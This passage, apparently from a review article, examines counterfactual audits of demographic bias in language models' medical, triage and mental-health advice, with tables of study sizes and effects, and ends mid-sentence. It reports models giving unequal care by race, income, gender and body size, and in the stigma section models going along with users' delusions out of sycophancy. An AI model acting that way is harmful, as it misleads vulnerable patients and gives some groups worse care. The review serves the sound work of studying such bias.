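The dizziness test also suggests that identity matters most in ambiguous cases, since the differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This pattern would appear even if identity always multiplied the odds of a referral by the same amount. The odds ratio of 1.63, for example, raises the referral rate from 50% to 62% when the symptoms leave the model undecided, but only from 95% to about 97% when they already point strongly to a referral. Real patients often arrive with vague complaints, so tests that use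 textbook cases may underestimate the problem.

### Emergency triage

Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, is a convenient test of bias because hospitals already express it as a number. The Emergency Severity Index, the main American scale, runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for patients whose needs are not urgent.

Lee and colleagues gave seven models real emergency records and varied the patient's sex and race in 12 combinations. The journal version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), used 2,280 scenarios, with 12 versions of each of 190 patients. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average score of 2.38 and White men 3.05, rating the women about two thirds of a level more urgent. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, showed a similar gap in the same direction. In Llama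 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, race had a statistically significant effect, but the gap between any two groups was at most 0.06 of a level, which would hardly matter in practice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex or race. The papers' conclusion that all the models have demographic preferences is therefore too broad.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested the effect of gender on a larger scale, using five newer models. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston hospital, adding an invented first name and changing the gender within each pair. The share of pairs in which the two cases received different urgency ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs, but in only 0.4% when the researchers ran an identical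 prompt again, so chance explains little of its result. The paper's summary doesn't give this comparison for the other models.

The direction of the gender bias depended on the model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two patients in a pair different ratings, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.34 to 1. Nemotron-3-Super changed its ratings most often, but it disadvantaged men and women almost equally often. A hospital that compared only the average ratings of men and women would find little wrong with Nemotron-3-Super, even though gender could affect the ratings of almost half the hospital's patients.

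Young and Matthews summarise a test by Guerra-Adames and colleagues that found a smaller effect. The test used more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital, and identical cases received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman.

### Insurance, nursing care and childhood obesity

Most of these tests use American categories and models trained largely on English text. Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. Each model answered 32 versions of each case 25 times, for a total of 45,600 responses. Insurance had the most consistent effect. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured patients, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Qwen accounted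 for most of the difference. The effects of ethnicity (1.1 points) and income (0.8 points) were small, and identity made no significant difference to recommendations for scans.

The diagnoses were less stable. Identity changed how high the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently did worse. For a patient with a panic attack, Qwen listed the correct diagnosis among its top three 98% of the time if the patient had only a primary education, and 31% of the time if the patient had been to university. This difference would almost disappear in an average over all 19 cases.

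For *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write nursing care plans for a heart patient who becomes upset and insults the nurse after failed attempts to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence in 96 combinations and ran each 100 times. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than plans for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for elderly patients more often included family support and pain relief, which may be sensible.

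Experienced cardiac nurses rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5, and scored those for low-income patients 0.33 points higher for completeness than those for middle-income patients. This suggests that GPT-4 served poor patients better, although counting topics alone would suggest the opposite. The nurses also scored plans for men 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women. The test used a single unusual scenario, so it provides little evidence about nursing in general.

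Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in only one respect, such as race or household income. The researchers used the chatbots' public websites, with models from late 2025 and early 2026. When both children also had a risk factor such as poor diet or short sleep, the chatbots chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons. Six of the seven also chose the Black child over the White child in most comparisons. ChatGPT always rated those two children as equal.

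These answers reflect statistics, since obesity is more common among poor children and, in the United States, among Black children. But the prompt stated that all other conditions were equal. If poverty raises the risk through diet, sleep and exercise, and the two children are alike in all of these, there is little reason to expect a difference. The test also asks for the comparison openly, so it measures what a chatbot will say about groups when asked directly. A chatbot that answers "equal" here might still give two families different advice in separate conversations.

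The table compares the tests. Their results are not equally informative, because a thousand runs of a single case provide less information about medicine than a thousand different cases run once each.

| Test | Models | Design | Size | Main effect of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, emergency care | 9 | 1,000 cases, 32 versions | 1.7 million outputs | More urgent care and mental health evaluation for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients; more scans for high-income patients |
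| Levartovsky and colleagues, gastroenterology | 10 | 100 cases, 34 versions | 136,000 responses | More mental health referral for homeless, low-income and some transgender patients |
| Tessler and colleagues, dizziness | 12 | 100 cases, 34 versions, 10 runs | 2,040,000 responses | Less mental health referral for homeless patients and Black transgender women |
| Lee and colleagues, triage | 7 | 190 patients, 12 versions | 2,280 scenarios | Urgency varied with race or sex in five models, not in the other two |
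| Young and Matthews, triage | 5 | 9,346 pairs of cases, four kinds of prompt | 374,275 ratings | Gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of ratings; two models rated women as less urgent |
| Liu and colleagues, Chinese models | 3 | 19 cases, 32 versions, 25 runs | 45,600 responses | More referral elsewhere for uninsured patients |
| Bai and colleagues, nursing plans | 1 | 1 case, 96 versions, 100 runs | 9,600 plans | Different topics by income, age and sex; ratings sometimes favoured low-income patients |
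| Wang and colleagues, childhood obesity | 7 | 78 questions, 3 runs | 1,638 outputs | Higher risk attributed to low-income children |

### How clear and how accurate the advice is

Two patients can get the same recommendation, but in wording that is much harder for one of them to follow. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) simulated patients of different sex, age and ethnicity who asked the same medical questions. The answers to Indigenous and intersex patients were more complex and less readable, and the differences grew when the researchers combined identities. Readability formulas typically rely on features such as word and sentence length, so they don't measure whether the advice is correct or whether a patient understood it. A longer answer might contain a useful warning. Still, readability matters more for a chatbot than for a tool that advises doctors, because a patient at home may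 have nobody to explain the answer.

Researchers can test accuracy with exam questions, which have an agreed right answer. On FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's identity, accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points across 12 models, according to Young and Matthews. In another test they summarise, by Purkayastha and colleagues, adding a line about the patient's identity changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. That figure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

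Reviewers with medical training found a less clear pattern in open-ended answers. A study summarised by Stanford Health Care compared four models' answers to prompts with and without a mention of an LGBTQIA+ identity. The reviewers judged 43% to 62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned such an identity, and 47% to 65% when it did not. Inaccuracy was the most common fault with both kinds of prompt. Bias was more severe when the prompt mentioned an identity, but the overall rates of inappropriate answers do not show this.

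### What changing the identity can prove

Researchers using hospital records struggle to separate the effect of race from the effects of income, illness and access to care. A counterfactual audit avoids this problem because the tester writes every version of the prompt. If the versions get different results over enough repeated runs, the added words caused the difference. This finding applies only to the model tested and those words.

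Calling the difference bias assumes that the advice should be the same. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that urgency should not depend on sex or race because current triage guidelines contain no rules for either, though they concede that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. The assumption is harder to defend for some other identities. Homelessness, for instance, makes it more difficult to keep a wound clean or return for a check-up, so a good doctor might admit a homeless patient sooner. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of sexual orientation and religion in medical questions, notes more generally that an identity cue may be statistically associated with particular conditions or risks.

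Like many audits, the same study used a fixed sentence to state the patient's identity, and it warns that other wording could make the effect larger or smaller. Real notes mention a patient's background in many ways and places. A sentence that stands out in an otherwise plain case may also lead the model to treat the identity as important, much as an exam candidate assumes that every detail in a question is there for a reason. The effect would then be larger than with a real record, where the same fact appears among hundreds of others.

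None of these tests measured harm to patients. Harm occurs only if the patient's identity changes the advice, somebody acts on the change, and the patient's health worsens as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that identity changes the advice for 5% of patients, that half of those patients or their doctors follow the changed advice, and that it worsens health in a tenth of those cases. The changed advice would then harm 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 of patients, or 1 in 400. An audit can estimate the first number, but the other two require studies of clinicians and patients.

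### When more care and less care both count as bias

Omar and colleagues treated extra mental health referrals for marginalised patients as a sign of bias, while Tessler and colleagues treated missing referrals the same way. Both can be right, because the definition of bias covers any difference that medical need does not justify. But a difference between groups doesn't show which group got the better advice. If inner-ear disorders are making homeless patients dizzy, psychiatric referrals could delay the right treatment, so their lower referral rate would benefit them. If panic attacks are the cause, the lower rate leaves more of them without help.

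What a referral means also depends on the health system. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher referral rate for uninsured patients in China as a possible refusal to treat people who may not be able to pay. They contrast this with GPT-4, which tended to refer patients to specialists or better-equipped hospitals. A test that only counts referrals would score both kinds of advice the same.

The stakes are clearer in triage, where under-triage can delay urgent treatment and over-triage takes staff and beds from other patients. When GPT-4o-mini rated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than White men with identical records, it may have overrated the women's urgency or underrated the men's. Telling which requires a correct rating for each case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a test on children's emergency cases, therefore reports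 under-triage and over-triage separately.

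## Stigma and unequal treatment in mental health advice

LLMs also change their mental health advice depending on the patient's identity, and some of the measured differences are far larger than those in general medicine. These differences are harder to interpret because psychiatrists may reasonably disagree about a patient's diagnosis, whereas testers can compare a triage rating with an agreed scale.

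### Why psychiatry is a hard case

A psychiatric diagnosis usually starts with an interview. The clinician has to turn often ambiguous, unstructured information into an assessment of the patient's mental state, which is the main basis for diagnosis and treatment, according to *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), from the science news service idw. No laboratory test can confirm the result. An LLM usually has even less information than the clinician because it receives only the words. A name or a mention of poverty can therefore change its conclusion more easily than if it also had a blood test result.

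Fong and Esposito (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, describe agreement among mental health practitioners as often poor to moderate. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with professionals on first-person accounts by people with personality disorders. The professionals recognised 67% and the models 98% of the cases of borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships. The models scored higher partly because they gave that diagnosis very freely, and they missed most cases of narcissistic personality disorder.

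Past diagnoses are also a poor standard for judging a model's answers about eating disorders and depression, as they are for schizophrenia and ADHD. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that many clinicians picture a patient with anorexia as a "skinny, White, affluent girl". They tend to miss the illness in men, people from ethnic minorities and poorer people. Clinicians also diagnose depression more readily in women than in men with the same symptoms, partly because depressed men more often become irritable or aggressive, or misuse alcohol or drugs. A model could copy these habits or overcorrect for them.

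### Same symptoms, different diagnosis or treatment

Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, looked at diagnosis and treatment separately. They gave ten psychiatric cases, covering five diagnoses, to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3. According to TechTarget, each case had three versions: one left out race, one used a name that population research associates with Black people, and one used the same name and stated that the patient was Black. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 answers for bias.

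In one study, language models often proposed worse treatment when the prompt stated or implied that the patient was Black, but their diagnoses changed little. A test that checked only the diagnosis would have missed most of the problem. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* reports that bias was scored from 0 to 3 and that schizophrenia cases produced the most. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, another summary, reports that most scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or below, which still allows for scores halfway up the scale.

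The test was small. Four models each answered three versions of ten cases once, giving 120 responses, so some of the differences may be chance. Because no version described a White patient, the study can't separate the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning any race at all.

Pendse, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Gender, Racial, and Ethnic Biases in Large Language Models*, took 97 training cases based on DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and changed names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the six models they tested, so they analysed it in detail. It gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases but added diagnoses not in the answer key in 70.3%. Its accuracy was higher for women and lower for non-binary patients, and did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity.

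Although GPT-4o was equally accurate across patient groups, its extra diagnoses and wording differed. It diagnosed antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour and used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men. An unfounded label of that kind could stay in a patient's records from one clinic to the next, even if the correct diagnosis is also recorded.

A rare diagnosis could go only to patients of colour by chance. Suppose that 30 of the 39 groups were people of colour and that GPT-4o produced a diagnosis three times at random. The probability that all three would go to patients of colour is (30 ÷ 39)³, or about 46%. The finding is convincing only if the diagnosis appeared many times.

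### Anorexia or depression

The largest racial differences come from McCalla and colleagues' own experiment. They tested ten models from five families on 1,152 vignettes about anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict their food and fear gaining weight. Each vignette began by stating the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income level and command of English, and whether they lived in a city. The models had to reply with a single diagnosis and no explanation.

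Half of the vignettes described a clear case of anorexia, and the models diagnosed it in nearly all of them, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous. In the published example, the patient has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event and become withdrawn. The models diagnosed anorexia in the ambiguous vignettes 23.6% of the time, and the rate varied greatly with the patient's race.

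| Patient in the ambiguous vignettes | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | Less often than White patients |

All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients. McCalla and colleagues write that Latine patients were "over 9 times more likely" than White patients to receive this diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The models diagnosed depression in 71% of Latine patients and 24.8% of White patients, a ratio of 2.9.

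The stereotype of the anorexia patient as a thin, wealthy White girl fits the low rates of anorexia diagnosis for Black, Latine and low-income patients, but not the high rate for Asian patients or the lower rate for women (17.5%) than for men (29.8%). The ten models also never diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 answers, which implies that they diagnosed it in about half of the White men. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning against gender stereotypes may have overcorrected. A result this extreme should be replicated, which would be easy because the vignettes are public.

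The format probably exaggerated the differences. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.1. That setting raises the probability of each possible answer to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives depression a probability of 55% and anorexia 45% for one patient, and the reverse for another. It will then answer "depression" about 88% of the time for the first patient and 12% for the second, so a 10-point difference in probability becomes a 76-point difference in answers. If the model could list both diagnoses, its answers for the two patients would be much more alike.

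It is also unclear which patients got the better answer. McCalla and colleagues consider the ambiguous cases mainly consistent with anorexia. But in their published example the patient denies any preoccupation with food or weight, and the assessment of body image finds nothing unusual, so many clinicians might consider depression first. The 576 ambiguous vignettes also seem to reuse just three clinical descriptions in different writing styles, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about psychiatry. The test did not include GPT-5 or Gemini, and Anthropic has since retired both Claude models that were tested.

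An older test using eating disorder cases found much less bias. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, took 30 published cases of anorexia or bulimia and made four versions of each, with a male or female patient who lived with a male or female partner. In late 2023 they asked ChatGPT-4 to fill in two questionnaires on each patient's behalf. It rated men's mental quality of life lower than women's (12.8 against 15.1). Sexual orientation made no significant difference, and neither gender nor orientation affected the ratings of eating disorder symptoms.

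That is weak evidence of bias. The difference in quality of life barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and it was one of six effects tested. If none of the six were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The symptom ratings could hardly have differed, because they averaged about 5.6 on a scale with a maximum of 6.

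### Guessing who has ADHD

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan gave GPT-4o a sentence about an ADHD symptom and asked it to choose between "women", "men" and "basketball", which they included to catch meaningless answers. This reverses the usual test, which gives the model a patient and asks for a diagnosis. In a second version, they replaced "women" and "men" with a woman's and a man's first name.

GPT-4o linked the symptoms to women far more strongly when the options were gender words than when they were names. For symptoms of inattention, it chose "women" in 80% of its valid answers but a woman's name in only 39%. For combinations of inattention and hyperactivity, the figures were 93% and 61%. In the Dutch clinical sample used as the baseline, women made up 59% and 61% of the corresponding patients. Testing with words alone would therefore have shown a strong lean towards women, while testing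 with names alone would have shown a lean towards men for inattention and no bias for the combined symptoms. Other audits have also found differences between stated labels and names.

Some of this gap may come from the order of the options. "Women" always came before "men", whereas the man's name always came before the woman's. If GPT-4o tended to choose the first option, that would push the results in the direction the researchers found. The task also measures which group the model associates with a symptom. A person who asks a chatbot about their own poor concentration is asking something different, so the result is at most weak evidence about the advice they would get.

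*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that models almost always assigned female sex to psychiatric cases, although depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. It argues that true prevalence cannot account for such uniform answers, but prevalence could explain them if a model picks the more likely sex each time, as with the invented patients in the teaching cases.

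Tests of this kind cannot show whether models recognise illness equally well in different groups. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) compared how accurately models screened White and non-White people for psychiatric conditions. For depression, all four models with published figures were less accurate for non-White people, by 4 to 8 percentage points. For anxiety, DeepSeek was right for 63% of White people and 48% of non-White people, while GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 71% of both. The gap for post-traumatic stress disorder was at most 4 points. The models may not have been reacting to race, since the groups may have described their symptoms differently. Whatever the cause, patients are worse off when a model misses their illness.

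### Stigma against schizophrenia and alcohol dependence

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) compared how models responded to different conditions, whereas the comparisons so far have been between people with the same symptoms. It used questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes. Five models read 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or, as a control, ordinary daily troubles. The descriptions also varied the person's gender, race and education. After each one, the models answered 14 multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would work closely with the person or have the person as a neighbour, and how likely the person was to be violent.

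An answer counted as stigmatising if it rejected social contact with the person or predicted that they would be violent. GPT-4o gave such answers 38% of the time overall and 43% of the time for alcohol dependence. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model in the test, the figures were 75% and 79%. No model gave stigmatising answers about people with daily troubles. Four of the five models showed significantly more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Every model always rejected having a person with alcohol dependence marry into the family, and Llama 3.1 405B almost always predicted that a person with schizophrenia would be violent.

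These rates came from prompts designed to make the models behave well. Moore and colleagues reviewed ten clinical guidelines and put a summary of them in the models' instructions, including the rule that therapists should not stigmatise. Without the summary, models showed as much stigma or more, with one exception.

Newer and larger models did not clearly show less stigma. Llama 3.1 405B showed more stigma than the 70-billion-parameter version but less than the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o did not differ significantly from Llama 2, which is more than a year older. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

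Such answers may not predict bad advice. A question about marriage into one's family doesn't literally apply to a chatbot, and its training text may include the attitudes of people who answered similar surveys. The researchers acknowledge that survey answers and behaviour can differ, in people as well as in models. The prediction of violence is perhaps the most worrying answer, because it could directly affect the advice a model gives a relative who asks whether it is safe to live with someone who has schizophrenia.

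Their second experiment was closer to real advice. The team wrote ten messages in which a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and checked each reply against clinical guidelines. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every model did so less than 80% of the time. The models handled mania well almost every time and suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B handled delusions well only about 45% of the time. Often the models went along with a false belief that a therapist would have gently questioned, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two messages for each symptom. Still, people with psychosis seem to have fared worst in both experiments, since the models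 expressed more stigma towards them and gave them worse replies.

### Who gets the safer answer

An AI model can give sound advice and still word it less warmly for some people than for others. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues tested GPT-4's replies to online posts from people seeking mental health support. The replies were less empathetic on average when the post suggested its writer was Black. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, and empathy ratings measure how replies are worded, not whether they help.

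A more recent paper, *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), measured how well models protect people at risk. It started with 97 real questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. Such questions often look like ordinary requests for advice about food, exercise or weight, and the person asking may not regard the behaviour as an illness. To answer safely, a model has to recognise the risk without treating every question about diet as a symptom.

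The researchers put the questions to three open-weight models, Gemma 4 from Google, Qwen 3.6 from Alibaba and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. Each model answered every question once without a profile of the user and 16 times with a short invented one. Each profile included two of three characteristics: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. About 70% of the profiles also mentioned an eating disorder. With 17 versions of 97 questions, each model gave 1,649 answers.

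An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, rated the risk of each answer in seven categories. They included encouraging disordered behaviour, helping to hide symptoms and repeating narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders. The judge, a version of Claude, gave 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The safety score is then

(sum of the points in all seven categories) ÷ 14.

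An answer with low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one would score (10 + 1 + 0) ÷ 14, or 79%. Gemma's average when it had a profile was close to that, at 79.5%. GLM averaged 82.8% and Qwen 67.7%.

The models often missed the risk when they had only the question. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a profile as with one, even though the forum's vocabulary contained many hints. Mentioning an eating disorder raised the score by 10 to 14 points, except in the category for narrow ideas about eating disorders, where scores fell. The models became more careful with their advice but often didn't correct misconceptions in the question. They refused to answer only 0.04% of the time.

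Body size made by far the largest difference between users. Answers to people with a low BMI scored about 15 percentage points higher than answers to people with a high BMI in Gemma and GLM, and about 25 percentage points higher in Qwen. On the 14-point scale, these gaps are about 2 and 3.5 points. A 2-point gap is equivalent to one category going from low risk to high. Women got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under 5 percentage points, or less than one point out of 14. Scores for Black and Asian users did not differ significantly.

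Some extra caution towards people with a low BMI is justified, because being severely underweight is dangerous in itself. The profiles also gave the user's target BMI, which can be a warning sign too. The difference of 15 to 25 points is not adjusted for these risks, so perhaps only part of it is bias. But people can have a serious eating disorder at any weight, and every question came from a forum for people with such disorders. A model that is less cautious because the user is heavier is probably missing a risk that is already evident from the question.

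Wang, Chu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin White women. McCalla and colleagues' results fit that explanation less well, since the models they tested diagnosed anorexia more readily in men and in Asian patients. The two teams used different models and tasks. A model might also diagnose anorexia in a man when a clinician's summary points to it, yet not raise the possibility when he asks about exercise.

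The grading is the weakest part of the study. One clinician checked answers to 30 of the questions and chose the same risk level as the judge 74% of the time. The judge rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the models were probably less safe than their scores suggest. Agreement was lowest in the category for narrow ideas about eating disorders.

The check also covered only answers to questions without a profile, but every comparison between groups depends on answers to questions with one. The judge could read the profile, so it may have applied different standards to different users. If the same stereotype led it to rate weight-loss advice as harmless for heavier people, its scores for those answers would be too generous, and the true gap would be wider than 15 to 25 points. Clinicians could test this by grading a sample of matched answers with the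 profile hidden.

All of these were first replies. The researchers expect that safety may decline over longer conversations, which they did not test. The profiles also did not include non-binary or transgender users.

### Simulated patients who match no real population

Researchers and companies can also use LLMs to play patients, for instance to train counsellors or test other chatbots. If the simulated patients are unrealistic, the resulting tools may work poorly with real ones. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested how realistic such patients are, using 28,800 simulated responses. Four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) filled in standard questionnaires as people from 120 groups, defined by race, gender identity, income level and relationship status. The prompts gave no symptoms and instructed the models to choose answers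 that were statistically likely for such a person.

Keough then compared the depression scores with results from a large US health survey. The questionnaire, the PHQ-8, asks about eight symptoms and gives a total from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more is the usual sign that someone may need treatment. The comparison covers only the 14,400 responses for people who are not transgender, because the survey does not identify transgender adults.

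| Depression score | US adults | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 to 19 | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| 20 to 24 | 0.6% | 0% |

The models made the typical simulated person too depressed but produced no one with the most severe depression. At the survey's rate, about 86 of the 14,400 responses would have scored 20 or more, but none did. Testing a chatbot only on these simulated people would leave out the patients who need help most urgently.

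Individual responses looked believable. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or a loss of interest, and only 2.7% of the responses with raised scores broke that rule, compared with about 10% expected by chance. A clinician reading the cases one at a time would probably notice nothing wrong. The answers were also unstable. When Keough ran the same prompt twice, the simulated person fell into a different severity category about a third of the time.

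The choice of comparison explains some of the excess. Depression has become more common since most of the survey data were collected, and people who fill in a screening questionnaire at a clinic tend to score higher than the general public. The excess shrinks to about half when the comparison group is primary care patients, and it reverses only when the group is people entering treatment for severe depression.

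The error also varied between groups, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct it. The simulated scores were 5.5 points too high for low-income people and 2.8 points too high for high-income people. The low-income error shrank by about 1.3 points when Keough compared the simulated people with low-income adults on Medicaid, the public insurance mentioned in their profiles. Racial differences mostly disappeared in the simulation. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey, but simulated Black adults scored 0.13 points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

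In the anorexia experiment, every model diagnosed depression much more often in Black patients. But when Keough's models had only a person's background and no symptoms, two of the four scored Black people slightly higher for depression than White people, and the other two scored them lower. Race may therefore matter mainly when a model has to choose between two diagnoses that both fit, rather than leading models to rate Black people as more depressed in general.

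## Why audits reach different verdicts

Some audits find that a patient's identity changes a model's advice in a large share of cases, while some careful recent ones find almost no effect. The models that McCalla and colleagues tested diagnosed depression almost three times as often in Latine patients as in White patients with the same symptoms. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The two audits used different models and illnesses. Audits also differ in how they signal identity, treat random variation and phrase the question, and any of these differences can change the result.

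### Labels, names, dialect and earlier messages

Most auditors signal the patient's identity with a single cue, such as a label or a first name, and assume that another cue would give the same result. The ADHD test of GPT-4o suggested that this assumption is wrong, because gender words and first names gave different results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2).

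The prompts asked for advice about health, pay or the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. The researchers signalled the user's race and gender by stating them in a note in the chatbot's memory ("User is a Black male"), by giving a first name in that note instead, or by putting a real person's earlier chatbot conversations before the question. They also signalled race alone by rewriting the question in African American English. They chose questions whose right answer did not depend on race or gender, so they could treat any difference between groups as bias.

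For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without any cue. They then correlated the shifts from pairs of cues across prompts. A correlation near 1 means that two cues moved the answers in much the same pattern.

| Cues compared, for users of the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
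| Names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

When prompts used the same type of cue, the shifts in answers for Black and White users correlated at 0.98, so the answers depended more on the type of cue than on the group it signalled.

The direction of the bias also varied between cues. For race, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results in eight of the study's nine combinations of model and topic, one favouring the first group and one the second. The count was the same for gender. Tonneau and colleagues used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference. A test with only one cue would have given the opposite direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

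Those shares are close to what would result if each cue pointed in a random direction. On average, about 31% of cues would then disagree with the majority in a set of four, counting two when they split evenly, and 25% would in a set of three. But the opposite results were too consistent across prompts to be chance, so each cue seems to have its own effect. Many of these effects were small, and names and earlier conversations usually produced almost no gap between Black and White users.

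Audits disagree partly because models often miss the cue meant to signal a user's group. When asked to guess the user's race in one study, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a stated label. The rate fell to 14.5% and 9.7%, respectively, from dialect, between 5% and 36% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. An audit that uses names may find no bias because the model did not connect the name with a group.

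A cue such as dialect also carries information besides race. OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two models, so it must have responded to the wording itself rather than to race. Black users would still get different advice if they use that wording more often than White users do.

On health advice alone, Llama 3.1 recommended medical care about 5 percentage points more often when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, after the researchers adjusted for the question and its reading level. The newest model, GPT-5.2, showed no such difference. But the models could only answer yes or no, so the test would have missed differences in explanation or tone.

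Even two names for the same group can give different results. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men when given only a name. Young and Matthews used two names for each group, so they could check where the difference came from. The average gap was 0.133 points on a ten-point scale when the White man was called Greg Baker, but only 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

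### Answers that change by themselves

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor, and an audit needs it to interpret its flip rate, the share of answers that change with the patient's identity. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor for AI agents that handle a patient in several steps, from triage to prescribing and referral. In one case, an agent received the same prompt twice about a patient with signs of heart damage, and recommended intensive care only the first time.

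The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared every pair of runs. Their main model changed its decision in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care but 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. A 12% rate of changed decisions could be strong evidence of an effect in one model and mostly noise in another.

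Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's wording reduces changes in its decisions but doesn't always eliminate them. It eliminated them in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through a company's server still changed its decision in 2.3% of comparisons. The results of an audit with this setting also may not apply to a product that runs with the usual randomness.

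An invented example shows how to separate noise from bias. An auditor asks a model whether to admit 1,000 patients, presenting each once as a man and once as a woman. In 70 pairs the model admits only the man, and in 50 it admits only the woman. The flip rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, but the net difference is only 20 pairs, or 2 percentage points. If gender had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 120 tosses has a standard deviation of √120, or about 11, so the test is

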